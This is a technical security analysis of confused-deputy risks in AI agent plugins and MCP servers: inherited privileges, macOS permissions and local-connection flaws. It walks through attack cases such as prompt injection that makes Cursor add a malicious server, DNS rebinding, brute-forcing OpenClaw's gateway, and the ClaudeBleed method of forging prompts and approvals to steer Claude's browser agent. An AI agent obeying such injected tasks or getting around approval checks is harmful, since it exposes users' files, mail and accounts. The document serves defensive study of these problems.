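Storing consent for each client gives the deputy better records about its callers. Hardy preferred a design in which the deputy doesn't need such records. Each request must include a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. (This is narrower than the "capability" in "pre-approved capability" or "capability gating".) The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file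 would have no capability for it to supply.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) traces the problem to ambient authority, which it defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a program opens a file on Unix, it supplies only a name. The system then grants or refuses access, and the program does not select which permission to use. Because names and permissions are separate, a caller can name a file it is not allowed to open and have the deputy open it with the deputy's own permission.

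A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability. A program receives this handle when it opens a file, and can pass it to another program over a Unix domain socket. A plugin could require callers to open files themselves and pass it the descriptors. If the plugin read files only this way, its file-reading tool would give callers no added authority, because they could only pass descriptors for files they could already open. For a database, the plugin would require each caller to supply its own login instead of keeping one for all callers.

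MCP tools generally work with names instead. The model writes a file path or a record number, and the server uses its own access to act on it. Some servers also issue handles, such as a shopping cart number, so that later requests can refer to earlier work. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends tying each handle to a verified user. That is sensible for a number that someone could guess or copy, but the server still depends on knowing who its caller is.

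### Objections to capabilities

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be contained and revoked, contrary to two old objections. They say that in most capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to programs it already has access to. The owner can also hand out a reference to a forwarder, an intermediary that passes requests on, and later switch the forwarder off. Containment depends on the system controlling the transfer of capabilities separately from data, but plugins often use bearer tokens, which are plain strings that a program can copy into any message or file.

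*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves, in a small model programming language, that capabilities do not stop every confused-deputy attack. In its basic definition, a program is safe if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot influence what ends up there or could have written the same thing directly.

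Capabilities make the compiler's debugging output safe under this definition. They fail in three other cases, in all of which the deputy already has the permission it needs:

- The deputy copies a value that the attacker supplied into a protected location, much as a web server might pass hostile input to a database.
- The attacker controls a setting that determines which of two values the deputy writes.
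- The deputy finds a permission already stored in memory and uses it to write the attacker's value.

Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities are enough to prevent confused deputy attacks if deputies start with no protected permissions of their own and cannot obtain any from memory. They concede that such restrictions make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". Most plugins that hold a login would violate these restrictions. For example, if a plugin can post only to one project in the user's company account, a caller cannot redirect the post but can still choose the text posted under the user's name.

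Rajani and colleagues instead track the provenance of each value. Their system labels each value by the least trusted party that influenced it, and keeps values with low-trust labels out of protected locations. The full version stops all the attacks in their model language, but adds work while the program runs. Even the simpler version blocks some harmless programs. Developers also have to mark exceptions, since a compiler's billing record should depend on what the user compiled. Tracking would be harder still for an agent, because any untrusted text the model has read may have influenced everything it writes afterwards.

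*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) accepts that capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but points out that a program may hold several unrelated authorities over many steps. Gallo's *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) would limit each action to the authority of the request that caused it. This requires proof that the action continues an earlier grant.

Some people who favour capabilities also doubt that developers will use them so strictly. *Confused deputy*, a post on a mailing list for capability researchers, calls identifying every resource by capability a "severe restriction" that many normal deputies will not meet. The post says most of these deputies will be safe anyway, and that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids "rights amplification", which means combining two permissions to do something that neither allows alone. A plugin that takes a record number from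 a caller and adds the user's login comes close to rights amplification on every call.

Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Ordinary desktop systems combine the two. A plugin may accept file descriptors from its callers, but it still runs under the user's account, so a single tool that accepts a file name can expose all of that account's authority to callers.

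## Which privileges does a plugin inherit, and from whom?

A plugin gets most of its ambient authority when the host application launches it as a child process, because the operating system gives the child many of the parent's rights. Nobody has to grant the plugin these rights explicitly, and the approval prompts for individual tool calls don't list them.

### What passes from parent to child

The security company Cantina analyzed the launch code in MCP's official developer kits. The host application supplies a command, its arguments, a working directory and any extra environment variables (named text values that a process receives when it starts). The kit then runs the command and connects pipes to its input and output. The kit has no setting for a different user account or a sandbox, so the server runs under the host application's account and limits unless the command itself changes them.

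The main desktop operating systems differ in what they pass on:

| | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The parent's user and groups | The same, plus a link to the app responsible for privacy permissions | A copy of the parent's access token, which lists its user, groups and privileges |
| Environment variables | Whatever the parent passes, usually all of its own | As on Linux | All of the parent's, unless it supplies another set |
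| Open files | Stay open unless the parent marked them to close | As on Linux | Pass on only if the parent marked them inheritable and turns inheritance on |
| Working directory | The parent's, unless it sets another | As on Linux | As on Linux |
| Sandbox limits | Pass on, and the child cannot remove them | Pass on | Normally pass on |

If someone starts the host application with administrator rights, its plugins have them too. Many programs look for settings in their working directory, so a plugin that starts in a project folder may load settings that a stranger wrote.

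A helper program started by an MCP server can inherit the server's open files, including its end of the stdio connection to the client. If the server doesn't close the helper's copy of that connection, a compromised helper could intercept the client's requests or forge the server's replies. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes this case but gives the risk as the helper posing as the client, which would be harder from the server's end.

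### Secrets in environment variables

According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a local server's configuration entry holds a command and its arguments, and some servers also need environment variables for authentication. Database servers typically get their username and password from the environment or a configuration file, as *MAP* (2026) explains. The database checks that login but generally doesn't identify which agent or server process the query came from. If several servers share one login, each has every permission that any of them needs.

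When the official kits start a server, they give it only a short default list of environment variables, such as the home folder and the search path for programs, plus any that the configuration adds. A cloud key that the user set in a terminal therefore doesn't reach the server automatically. But a host application with its own launch code may pass on all its variables, and a server that starts a helper usually passes on all its own, including the database password.

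On Linux, other programs under the same account can normally read the environment variables a process started with, but other ordinary accounts cannot. By default, though, any account on the machine can read the process's command-line arguments, including any password in them.

### How macOS decides whose permission applies

macOS also restricts which programs can read certain folders or record the screen. The subsystem that manages these permissions is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). An engineer explains its file rules in Apple's *Files and Storage* forum. They apply to every process, even one running as root, the Unix administrator account.

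A plugin often has no window and no name that the user would recognise. macOS therefore looks for the "responsible code", usually the app that started the process:

1. The plugin tries to read a protected folder.
2. macOS generally follows the chain from child process to parent until it finds the responsible app.
3. If the user has given that app permission, the plugin can read the folder without a prompt.
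4. If the user has not yet decided, macOS may show a prompt with the app's name. It records the answer for the whole app and doesn't ask again.

Apple designed this for helper tools inside an app, where one decision should cover all the parts. In an editor that runs agent plugins, a user who clicks "OK" for one plugin has therefore normally approved the others too, including any they install later.

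Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* demonstrates the effect with a small program that reads the user's calendar. Opening the program from the Finder produced a permission prompt that named the program, while running it from iTerm, a terminal app, produced one that named iTerm. VS Code was also responsible for programs it started. The post is several years old, but in *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* an Apple engineer reports a similar result on macOS 15.7.1. He gave a test app permission to monitor keyboard input, then moved the monitoring into a child process, where it worked without a new prompt.

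The engineer was replying to a developer whose child process had not received its parent's permissions. Apple says that macOS uses heuristics to find the responsible app, and that a child process can break its link to that app, for instance by detaching to run in the background. In *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, Apple declines to explain the implementation because it is complex and may change. A plugin developer therefore can't count on a child process either getting or being denied its parent's permissions.

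The broadest file permission in macOS, Full Disk Access, covers nearly all protected files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) warns that giving it to Terminal gives it to every command-line tool that runs there. This would normally include a coding agent and its plugins. The permission also applies to the whole Mac, unlike permissions for individual folders, which apply to one user.

A plugin may be able to write to protected folders even without permission to access them. The Eclectic Light Company tested macOS 26.4 and found that the folder controls restricted only reading, so programs could still write wherever ordinary file permissions allowed.

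Apple has begun to narrow Full Disk Access. In October 2026 it warned that some developers were using the permission to expose files, mail and messages without users' full understanding. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) connects the warning to a journalist's complaint that Meta's Muse agent had read and uploaded his messages without permission. Meta says this access required a separate Messages setting, which the journalist says he declined but later found turned on.

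macOS 27.3, still in beta, encourages users to choose specific folders instead. Earlier grants remain in effect, so a terminal that already had Full Disk Access keeps it. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, criticised an early beta because apps could neither request particular folders nor find out which ones the user had chosen. A later beta lets apps request specific folders, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. Users still make the choice for an app, so its plugins would normally share whatever folders it receives.

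### Longer chains and wider rights

Few plugins run as a single process. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined plugin code and found that servers start other programs to run helper tools. For example, a Git server may start Git, which may run scripts stored with the repository. Each new process normally inherits the user's account, and on macOS it usually remains under the same responsible app.

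The server's code can also change after installation, because some configurations name a package launcher that downloads and runs the newest version. The new version inherits the same rights, even if the user only checked an earlier one. Whatever the version, its code runs as soon as the host application launches the server, before the user has approved any tool call.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, studied the gap between what a tool's description promises and which files it can access. They consider a tool *t* in a particular installation *d*. *B*(*t*; *d*) is the set of file reads and writes that the tool's description and the installation justify. Reach(*t*) is the set that an attacker can cause by influencing the tool's arguments, for example through text the agent reads. The tool has a flaw when

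Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*; *d*),

meaning that the attacker can reach at least one file that the tool has no reason to touch.

Anthropic's own Git server had this flaw. Its tool for preparing a change did not check that the files were inside the repository the user had chosen. A later call to display the change could return the contents of a private file from elsewhere on the computer. The user might have approved both calls as ordinary Git operations.

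Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and classified 4,806 of them by function. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could access files although their main function was something else. That figure is only a rough warning sign, since a server that remembers notes, for example, has good reason to access files. The stronger evidence is the 150 flaws that the researchers confirmed by running the tools, in most cases by having a tool return a fake credential they had planted. The tests assumed that the agent would make the harmful call, so they don't measure how often an attacker could persuade it to.

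### The dispute over stdio launches

In April 2026, OX Security objected in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the official kits run whatever command the configuration names. A kit has to start the program to check whether it is an MCP server. If it isn't, the connection fails, but the command has already run.

OX calls this an architectural flaw that every developer who uses the kits inherits. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and listed ten vulnerable products. They asked Anthropic to restrict the kits to an approved list of commands, or to servers declared in a manifest. They argued that one such change would protect all the products built on the kits. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) also described the problem as one of unsafe defaults.

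According to OX, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", reasoning that the stdio model is a secure default and that developers are responsible for sanitising what they put into it. Cantina quotes the notes of an earlier meeting of MCP's maintainers, on 31 March: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The project's security policy is likewise based on the assumption that anyone who runs a server has already let its code run on the machine. On this view, a launcher is supposed to start programs, and the flaw is in any product that lets a stranger choose which program it starts.

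OX's cases mostly fit Anthropic's account of where the error lies. In six of the ten products, the attacker could supply the command through a web interface. Three of the ten had patches when OX published, although the kits had not changed. But so many developers made the same mistake that the default is probably too easy to misuse, and a safer default could have prevented some of these flaws.

An approved list of commands would still offer limited protection. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had such a list, and OX got past it by giving an approved package launcher different arguments. A manifest would help only if the attacker could not edit it. OX's figures are weak evidence of exposure, because 150 million is a count of downloads and 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable installations.

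### Who can write the configuration

Whichever side is right, anyone who can change a server's command can choose a program that will run with the plugin's inherited rights. Changing only the arguments or environment variables may be enough. An attacker who can write to the text file that holds these settings can therefore run commands without finding a flaw in the plugin.

Cantina describes an attack on the code editor Cursor in which text that the agent read could make it add a new server to Cursor's configuration, and Cursor would then run the attacker's command. The fix stopped the agent from writing to configuration files without the user's approval. MCP's guidance requires host applications that offer one-click server installation to show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and obtain explicit consent. This protects the user when a server is first added, but a program that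 edits the configuration file later may never trigger the consent prompt.

The value of write access to the configuration depends on what the attacker could already do. A sandboxed program that can edit the configuration may get a command to run outside its sandbox. A person with another account gains the user's rights if the configuration folder's permissions let them write to it. An unrestricted program can already run commands as the user, so on Linux and Windows it usually gains little beyond a way to start again in later sessions.

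On macOS, even an unrestricted hostile program may gain permissions by adding itself to the host application's configuration as a server. The host application will then start the program, and macOS will normally treat the host application as responsible for it. If the user has let the host application read the Documents folder, the program can read it without a prompt, even if the user never gave the program that permission.

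### Cutting the inheritance

A host application can start each server with an almost empty environment and add only the variables that server needs. This keeps unrelated keys away from the server and its helpers, but it may break plugins that rely on network proxy settings or on a variable that points to the user's SSH keys. It also does not protect keys stored in files, which the server can still open under the user's account.

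Running the plugin under a separate account with fewer rights protects those files. But the plugin also loses access to the project it is supposed to edit and to the user's saved logins, until someone shares them with the new account.

A sandbox can run a plugin under the same account with fewer rights. *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, from the software company Archestra, recommends a container without the user's home folder, with few environment variables and with network connections blocked by default. A Git server in such a container couldn't read the user's cloud keys, but it also couldn't use their Git settings or SSH key to upload changes. Any plugin that calls an outside service would fail until someone permitted the connection.

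The 150 confirmed flaws provide some evidence that tighter limits can work. For each flaw, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack and made a legitimate call inside a sandbox. Every time, the attack failed and the legitimate call succeeded. However, the 150 included only flaws that met both conditions, so the result does not show how many other servers a sandbox would break. The sandbox also left the working directory open, so it would not protect a password stored in the project.

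On macOS, a host application can disclaim responsibility for a program it starts, so that the program needs its own privacy permissions. Qt adopted this approach for its editor, Qt Creator, and warned that some programs might need changes because they would no longer inherit certain special rights from the editor.

The approach works less well for plugins written as scripts. macOS can't distinguish a script's file operations from those of the interpreter that runs it, such as Python, so permission for one script may cover every script that uses the same interpreter. Apple recommends packaging the script as a standalone program. The program also needs a stable code signature, or macOS will treat each update as new software and ask for permission again.

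None of these measures limits the logins a plugin legitimately holds, so even a tightly sandboxed database plugin needs its own database account with only the access its task requires.

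## How can other programs reach a plugin through its local connections?

Another program can use a plugin's inherited rights only if it can send the plugin a request. On a desktop computer, the usual routes are a loopback port and the channels that connect a browser extension to web pages and local programs.

### What a loopback address shows about the caller

When a program connects to a loopback port, the server receives the caller's address and a temporary port number, neither of which identifies the program. The address is normally 127.0.0.1 for every local caller, including programs in other user accounts, and the operating system usually picks a new port number for each connection.

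A request from a loopback address may have started on another computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can receive chat messages through an app called BlueBubbles. OpenClaw's handler for these messages used to treat any request from a loopback address as authenticated. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), this failed behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside traffic and forwards it to a local server. The proxy connected to OpenClaw over loopback, so requests from strangers looked local and bypassed the password.

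### How a browser carries a web page's request to loopback

A script in a web page can only open network connections through the browser, which is an ordinary program on the user's computer. If the script requests a loopback address, the local server receives a connection from the browser, so the caller appears to be local.

The same-origin policy offers only partial protection. An origin is a site's protocol, host name and port, and the policy mainly prevents a page from reading replies from other origins. How far a request gets depends on its type:

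- **Simple requests**, such as submitted forms. The browser sends these immediately. The page can't read the reply, but by then the server may have acted on the request.
- **Requests with a JSON body**, the format MCP uses. The browser first checks whether the server accepts such requests from the page's origin. The server answers with headers defined by a standard called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). If the headers admit every origin, the page can send the request and read the reply.
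- **WebSockets.** The browser opens the connection without this preliminary check. It includes the page's origin in a header, and the server has to reject origins it doesn't trust. If the server ignores the header, the page can send and receive messages freely.

DNS rebinding is another way around the policy. An attacker serves a page from their own domain and then changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats the origin as the same, so the page can read the local server's replies. A server can catch this by checking the origin header, as the MCP specification requires, but the official developer kits didn't always do so by default. According to CIRCL's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript SDK does not enable DNS rebinding protection* (2025), developers using the TypeScript kit had to turn the protection on themselves. Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* describes the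 same fault in the Python kit. In both kits, the flaw affected local web servers that ran without authentication.

Chrome's permission prompt for local requests did not cover WebSockets at first, as Chrome for Developers (2025) acknowledged. According to *Intent to Ship* on Chromestatus (2026), Chrome's developers delayed the fix several times while they discussed it with affected sites. They released it in April 2026. The two WebSocket flaws described below predate the fix, so even an up-to-date Chrome would not have warned the user.

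The restrictions may also fail to stop browser extensions. Koi, a security company, built a Chrome extension with no special permissions and connected it to a local MCP server that provides access to files. The extension listed the server's tools and used them without authenticating. It could also use a Slack MCP server. Koi tested an older MCP transport under an earlier set of Chrome restrictions that exempted extensions.

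### A server with no authentication

*CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Before version 1.0.216, OpenCode automatically started a web server on a loopback port, and any program that connected could run shell commands with the user's privileges. Callers could also read files and open an interactive terminal, according to OSV's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026).

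Any local process could connect to the server, and so could any website, because the server's CORS headers allowed every origin. The person who reported the flaw confirmed the website attack in Firefox and noted that Chrome might show a permission prompt. Other computers on the network could also connect if the user turned on an option that advertised the server to nearby devices.

OpenCode gave few new permissions to the malicious software packages and compromised applications that the advisory warns about, because these usually run under the user's own account already. Web pages, sandboxed programs and programs in other accounts gained far more, because OpenCode let them act with the user's full permissions.

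The reporter emailed the developers on 17 November 2025 and received no response. The advisory appeared in January 2026 and lists version 1.0.216 as the fix. OpenCode also stopped starting the server by default. These changes protected most users from ordinary websites, but if a user turned the server on, any local process or web page served from the user's own computer could still run code through it without authentication.

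### Servers that accepted any website

Anthropic's Claude Code extension connects a code editor to the Claude Code program in a terminal. The extension acts as an MCP server, and the terminal program connects to it through a WebSocket on loopback. Early versions did not authenticate these connections or check their web origin. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that a script could find the server by trying many ports, even though the server used a different port each time.

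Any page the user visited could therefore call the extension's tools. NVD's *CVE-2025-52882 Detail* separates the effects by editor. In VS Code and editors derived from it, the page could:

- read any file the user could read;
- see which files were open and what the user had selected;
- run code, but only if the user had a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) open and accepted a malicious prompt.

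In JetBrains editors, the page could see only the user's selections, the list of open files and any syntax errors. Datadog mentions that an attacker might run code but omits the notebook prompt this requires, so its summary makes the flaw sound somewhat worse than NVD's record does. Even without code execution, reading any file is serious because developers often keep cloud keys in files.

NVD classifies the flaw as a missing origin check, but Anthropic fixed it by requiring a secret token. Since version 1.0.24, the extension has stored the token in a lock file on the computer, and the terminal program must present it to connect. A web page can't read the file, so it can't connect even if it finds the port. The token also blocks local programs that can't read the file. An origin check would not have blocked them, because a program outside the browser can send any origin.

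An unrestricted program under the user's account can normally read the lock file, so the token does not keep it out, but the extension adds little to what that program can already do. Whether the token keeps out a program in another account depends on the lock file's permissions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) didn't clearly require an origin check on this connection. The requirement is in MCP's specification for Streamable HTTP, but the extension used a WebSocket, which is not one of the standard transports. Developers who choose a custom transport have to add the origin check themselves.

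MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, had a similar flaw with worse consequences. The developer opens its web interface in a browser, while a local proxy starts the servers under test and passes messages to them. According to Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, the vulnerable version of the proxy accepted requests from any web origin without authentication. It also listened on every network interface, so other computers might have been able to reach it.

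The proxy has to run a command to start a stdio server, so a hostile website that could reach the proxy could have it run any command the attacker chose, with the developer's privileges. Datadog Security Labs rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, at 9.4 out of 10. The proxy's maintainers received the report on 26 March 2025 and released the fix, version 0.14.1, on 13 June.

The repaired design uses an authentication token between the web interface and the proxy. This stops other websites, but the interface's own page now holds a token that can start programs. The Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker could get it in a proxy of this kind:

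1. A malicious MCP server gives the web interface a login address that contains a script.
2. The interface opens the address without checking its type, and the script runs inside the interface's page.
3. The script reads the proxy's token and sends a request with it.
4. The proxy accepts the token and runs the attacker's command.

The request would also pass an origin check, because it comes from the correct page. The guidance therefore recommends that the interface reject dangerous types of address and restrict which scripts can run on its page. It also suggests that the proxy should sandbox the programs it starts and require further authorisation for dangerous commands.

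### A password with exceptions for local callers

OpenClaw's gateway, a WebSocket server on loopback, controls the agent and passes commands to paired devices, such as phones and other computers. It requires callers to authenticate with a long random token or a password. *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (Luz, February 2026) showed that a website could still take over the gateway if the user had chosen a weak password.

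OpenClaw's own advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), identifies three faults that combined to make this possible:

- The gateway checked the web origin for its own control page but not for some other types of client.
- It limited wrong password attempts from other addresses, but not from loopback.
- It paired new devices automatically if they connected over loopback, while other devices needed the user's approval.

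A script on a web page could therefore connect, guess the password and register as a trusted device without prompting the user. In tests at Oasis Security, where Luz works, browser code made hundreds of guesses a second. At that rate, a script could try a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes. The gateway did not log the failed guesses.

Once paired, the attacker could send instructions to the agent, read its logs and configuration, and list the connected devices. Luz argues that for a typical developer this amounts to "full workstation compromise", since the agent could search private messages or run commands on any paired device. The OpenClaw advisory describes the flaw as serious but conditional, because the attack required password mode and a guessable password. An attacker could not realistically have guessed a long random token. Both descriptions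 are fair, but Luz's opening claim that "any website" could take control is true only under the advisory's conditions.

Many OpenClaw flaws were reported within a few weeks, so they are easy to mix up. This one is CVE-2026-32025. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes the same password attack and affected versions, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) links the number to OpenClaw's advisory. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* credits the account "luz-oasis", which OpenClaw also thanks. A record from NVD (2026) covers a separate flaw, fixed earlier in version 2026.2.14. A server that controlled OpenClaw's sandboxed browser accepted local requests without authentication, so a caller could run scripts in the browser's pages and copy login data.

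OpenClaw's developers fixed the password flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections from these other clients, limits their password attempts even over loopback, and no longer pairs them silently.

All three changes apply to connections from a browser. A local program that isn't a browser can leave out the origin header, and the older exceptions may then still apply. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway automatically approves pairing for direct loopback connections. Mintlify's *Security Guide* for OpenClaw lists loopback as exempt by default from the limit on password attempts. A sandboxed program with network access, or a program in another account, might therefore still be able to guess a weak password and pair without a prompt.

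The origin fix also left an exception for connections forwarded by a trusted proxy. In March 2026, vuln.today's *CVE-2026-32302* (2026) reported that browser connections with proxy headers could bypass the origin check when the gateway was in trusted-proxy mode. OpenClaw patched that route separately.

### A browser bridge approved in advance

Native messaging doesn't use loopback ports, so web pages and unrelated programs have no port to connect to. The browser starts the local helper program only for extensions listed in a manifest, so access depends on who decides which extensions are listed.

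In April 2026, the researcher Alexander Hanff found a manifest from Anthropic in the Brave browser on his Mac, although he had never installed an Anthropic extension. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* traces it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. The app had written identical manifests for seven browsers, some of which were not installed. Each manifest allowed extensions with any of three approved IDs to start Anthropic's helper outside the browser's sandbox, with the same permissions as the user.

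Hanff's evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the files is strong. The app's logs recorded 31 installations, and macOS had marked the manifests and the logs as created by the same application. He also reports that Claude Desktop rewrote the manifests whenever it started, so deleting them had no lasting effect. He saw no request for consent and no setting that listed the registrations.

He calls the bridge dormant spyware and argues that it breaches European privacy law. He also argues that an attacker who took over one of the three extensions, for instance through a malicious update, would already have a route out of the browser. The bridge would also be ready in any of the seven browsers the user installed later, and in every profile of that browser. Someone who keeps work and personal browsing in separate profiles would lose some of that separation.

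Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs "spyware" on macOS* (2026) considers the term "spyware" unfair because native messaging is a standard browser feature and the helper does nothing until a matching extension calls it. But it agrees that the manifests enlarge the attack surface and that Anthropic should have informed users. Malwarebytes asked Anthropic for a response but had not received one by 22 April.

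The milder reading fits the evidence better. Hanff describes what the bridge could do and reports no spying. A hostile program running under the user's account would gain little from these manifests, since it could write its own, as Claude Desktop did. The manifests matter more to an attacker who controls only an approved extension, because an extension can't write a manifest by itself. Even then, the attacker gets only the functions the helper offers, which may not include running arbitrary commands.

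The complaint about consent is harder to answer. The list restricts callers precisely, but Anthropic chose them without showing the user. Registering the bridge when the user installed an extension would have provided the same function with less ongoing exposure. The bridge was also unnecessary in some of the seven browsers. Anthropic's later announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, states that the extension does not yet run on Chromium-based browsers other than Chrome.

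Hanff also cites Anthropic's early tests of the extension, in which prompt injection succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. In the newer tests reported in Anthropic's later announcement, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with the current defences, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. However, these defences examine web content and the agent's actions, and were not designed to stop a hostile extension from giving the agent its task.

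### One extension can start another extension's agent

Claude's Chrome extension can read pages, click, and type on sites where the user is logged in. It also accepts messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, so the two can work together. In April 2026, the browser security company LayerX found that other extensions could use this connection, and called the flaw ClaudeBleed.

Chrome lets an extension run a script inside a web page. LayerX built an extension that declared no special permissions but ran a script on claude.ai. The script's messages had the site's origin, so Claude's extension accepted them. One type of message could contain any prompt, so the rogue extension could control what the agent attempted.

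In its demonstrations, LayerX had Claude share a private file from Google Drive, send an email and copy code from a private GitHub repository. Claude sometimes asked for confirmation, but LayerX's script could send the approval too. Some actions, such as sharing certain files that belonged to an organisation, stayed blocked until LayerX changed the labels on the page to make the action look harmless to Claude.

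This is a confused deputy in the strict sense. The rogue extension had no access to the user's email or files, while Claude's extension could use both. Chrome normally limits each extension to its own permissions, but the message connection let the rogue extension use those of Claude's extension.

The day after LayerX reported the issue, Anthropic replied that it already knew about it and had prepared a fix that removed the affected message handler. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the handler but added approval prompts for sensitive actions in a side panel that the rogue extension could not click. The prompts gave no protection if the user had chosen "Act without asking", and LayerX found a way to open a panel in that mode even when the user had not chosen it.

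Anthropic then restricted what outside callers could request. Manifold Security found that Claude's extension no longer accepted arbitrary prompts by this route, only nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Three were practice exercises and three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

A user starts one of these tasks by clicking a button on claude.ai. The extension did not check whether a person or a script had produced the click, although the browser supplies that information, so another extension with a script on the site could forge it. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the severity at 7.7. When "Act without asking" was on, the task ran silently, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6.

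Manifold also found that the side panel could start without permission checks if its address contained a particular setting. Only Claude's extension could create such an address, so this wasn't a working attack by itself. But if another flaw had let an outside caller choose the address, that caller could have bypassed the approval step.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic closed both reports. Anthropic treated the forged click as part of the earlier ClaudeBleed problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the panel setting as informative, reasoning that only the extension sets it, for tasks the user has already chosen to run unattended. That reasonably describes the present risk, but the security of the permission mode still relies on nobody finding another way to set the address.

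The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 in July and confirmed both mechanisms were still there. No patch was available as of 14 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observes that the list of tasks limited what callers could request but didn't restrict which callers could make requests. The restriction still helped, because a caller limited to nine tasks can do much less than one that can write any prompt. Rejecting forged clicks, as Manifold recommends, would close the demonstrated route, though a real click doesn't always show that the user understood what it would start.

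In its later general release, Claude's extension began automatically approving actions that a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, judged safe and consistent with the user's request. Users can turn this off. Anthropic presents the change as a defence against prompt injection and does not mention the possibility of other extensions sending Claude tasks. If a rogue extension could still forge a task, the classifier might judge Claude's actions consistent with the forged request. The approval box that protected users in the default mode would then offer less protection.

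### Checking the origin, a secret or the process

These cases involve three kinds of check, which are easy to treat as interchangeable because each can stop a hostile website.

| Check | What the server learns | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Web origin | Which site a browser request came from | Local programs that invent or omit the header, and other scripts running on an approved site |
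| Secret | That the caller has the token or password | Anyone who can read, steal or guess it |
| Process | Which program holds the other end of the connection | Hostile code inside an approved program |

An origin check works against web pages because the browser writes the origin header and the page's script cannot change it. The check does not protect against programs outside the browser. The Model Context Protocol requires a server to reject a request if its origin header is present and invalid, so the rule allows requests without the header. This is sensible because many legitimate clients are not browsers, but the check therefore cannot replace authentication.

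Requiring a secret can block unwanted connections from both web pages and local programs, provided only the intended callers can get it. OpenClaw relied on a password that an attacker could guess. MCP Inspector's token is hard to guess, but a hostile script in the right page could read it. Claude Code's token is stored in a file, so any program that can read the file can get the token.

A server can check which process is connecting instead of requiring a shared secret, but this check can be too coarse. A request from a web page comes from the browser, which runs scripts from many sites. A server that approved Chrome would approve all of those scripts unless it also checked the origin. Unix domain sockets can provide peer credentials that identify the process, but ordinary loopback connections do not.

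Native messaging identifies extensions more precisely, since the browser reports which extension is calling. Claude's extension didn't have this information for messages from claude.ai, because the rogue script ran as part of the page. LayerX recommends accepting messages from listed extensions instead of whole sites, adding authentication tokens, and tying each approval to one specific action. A token stored in the page would not be enough, since the rogue script might be able to read it.

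### What MCP's guidance would have stopped

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends, but does not require, that local servers use stdio, a token or a restricted socket. The table applies these measures to the cases above, including products that are not MCP servers.

| Case | stdio | Token | Restricted socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Would have stopped websites and unrelated programs, but also outside clients that need the server | Would have stopped websites and programs that could not get the token | Would have stopped websites and other accounts, but not the user's own programs |
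| Claude Code's editor extension | Poor fit, because the terminal program connects to an editor that is already running | Anthropic's fix | Would have stopped websites |
| MCP Inspector | Cannot connect the web interface to the proxy | Used in the repaired design | A web page cannot open one directly |
| OpenClaw's gateway | Poor fit for a server with several clients and devices | A long random token would have defeated the guessing | Would have stopped websites, but phones and the web dashboard need another route |
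| Claude Desktop's manifest | Already in use | Would not have obtained the user's consent | Would not have obtained the user's consent |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Does not apply to messages inside the browser | Would help only if other scripts on claude.ai could not get it | Does not apply to messages inside the browser |

A token would have stopped the website attacks on all four local servers, and it suits more designs than the alternatives. The token must be random, and the server must require it from every caller, including local ones. The origin check is still useful because it can block a hostile website even if the website has a stolen token.

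Stdio gives stronger separation where one client can start one server, and it leaves no token for another program to copy. But it isn't always an option for designs that need a web interface, several devices or an editor that is already open. Adding a local proxy to solve this exposes a port again, as MCP Inspector did, even though the server behind the proxy still uses stdio.

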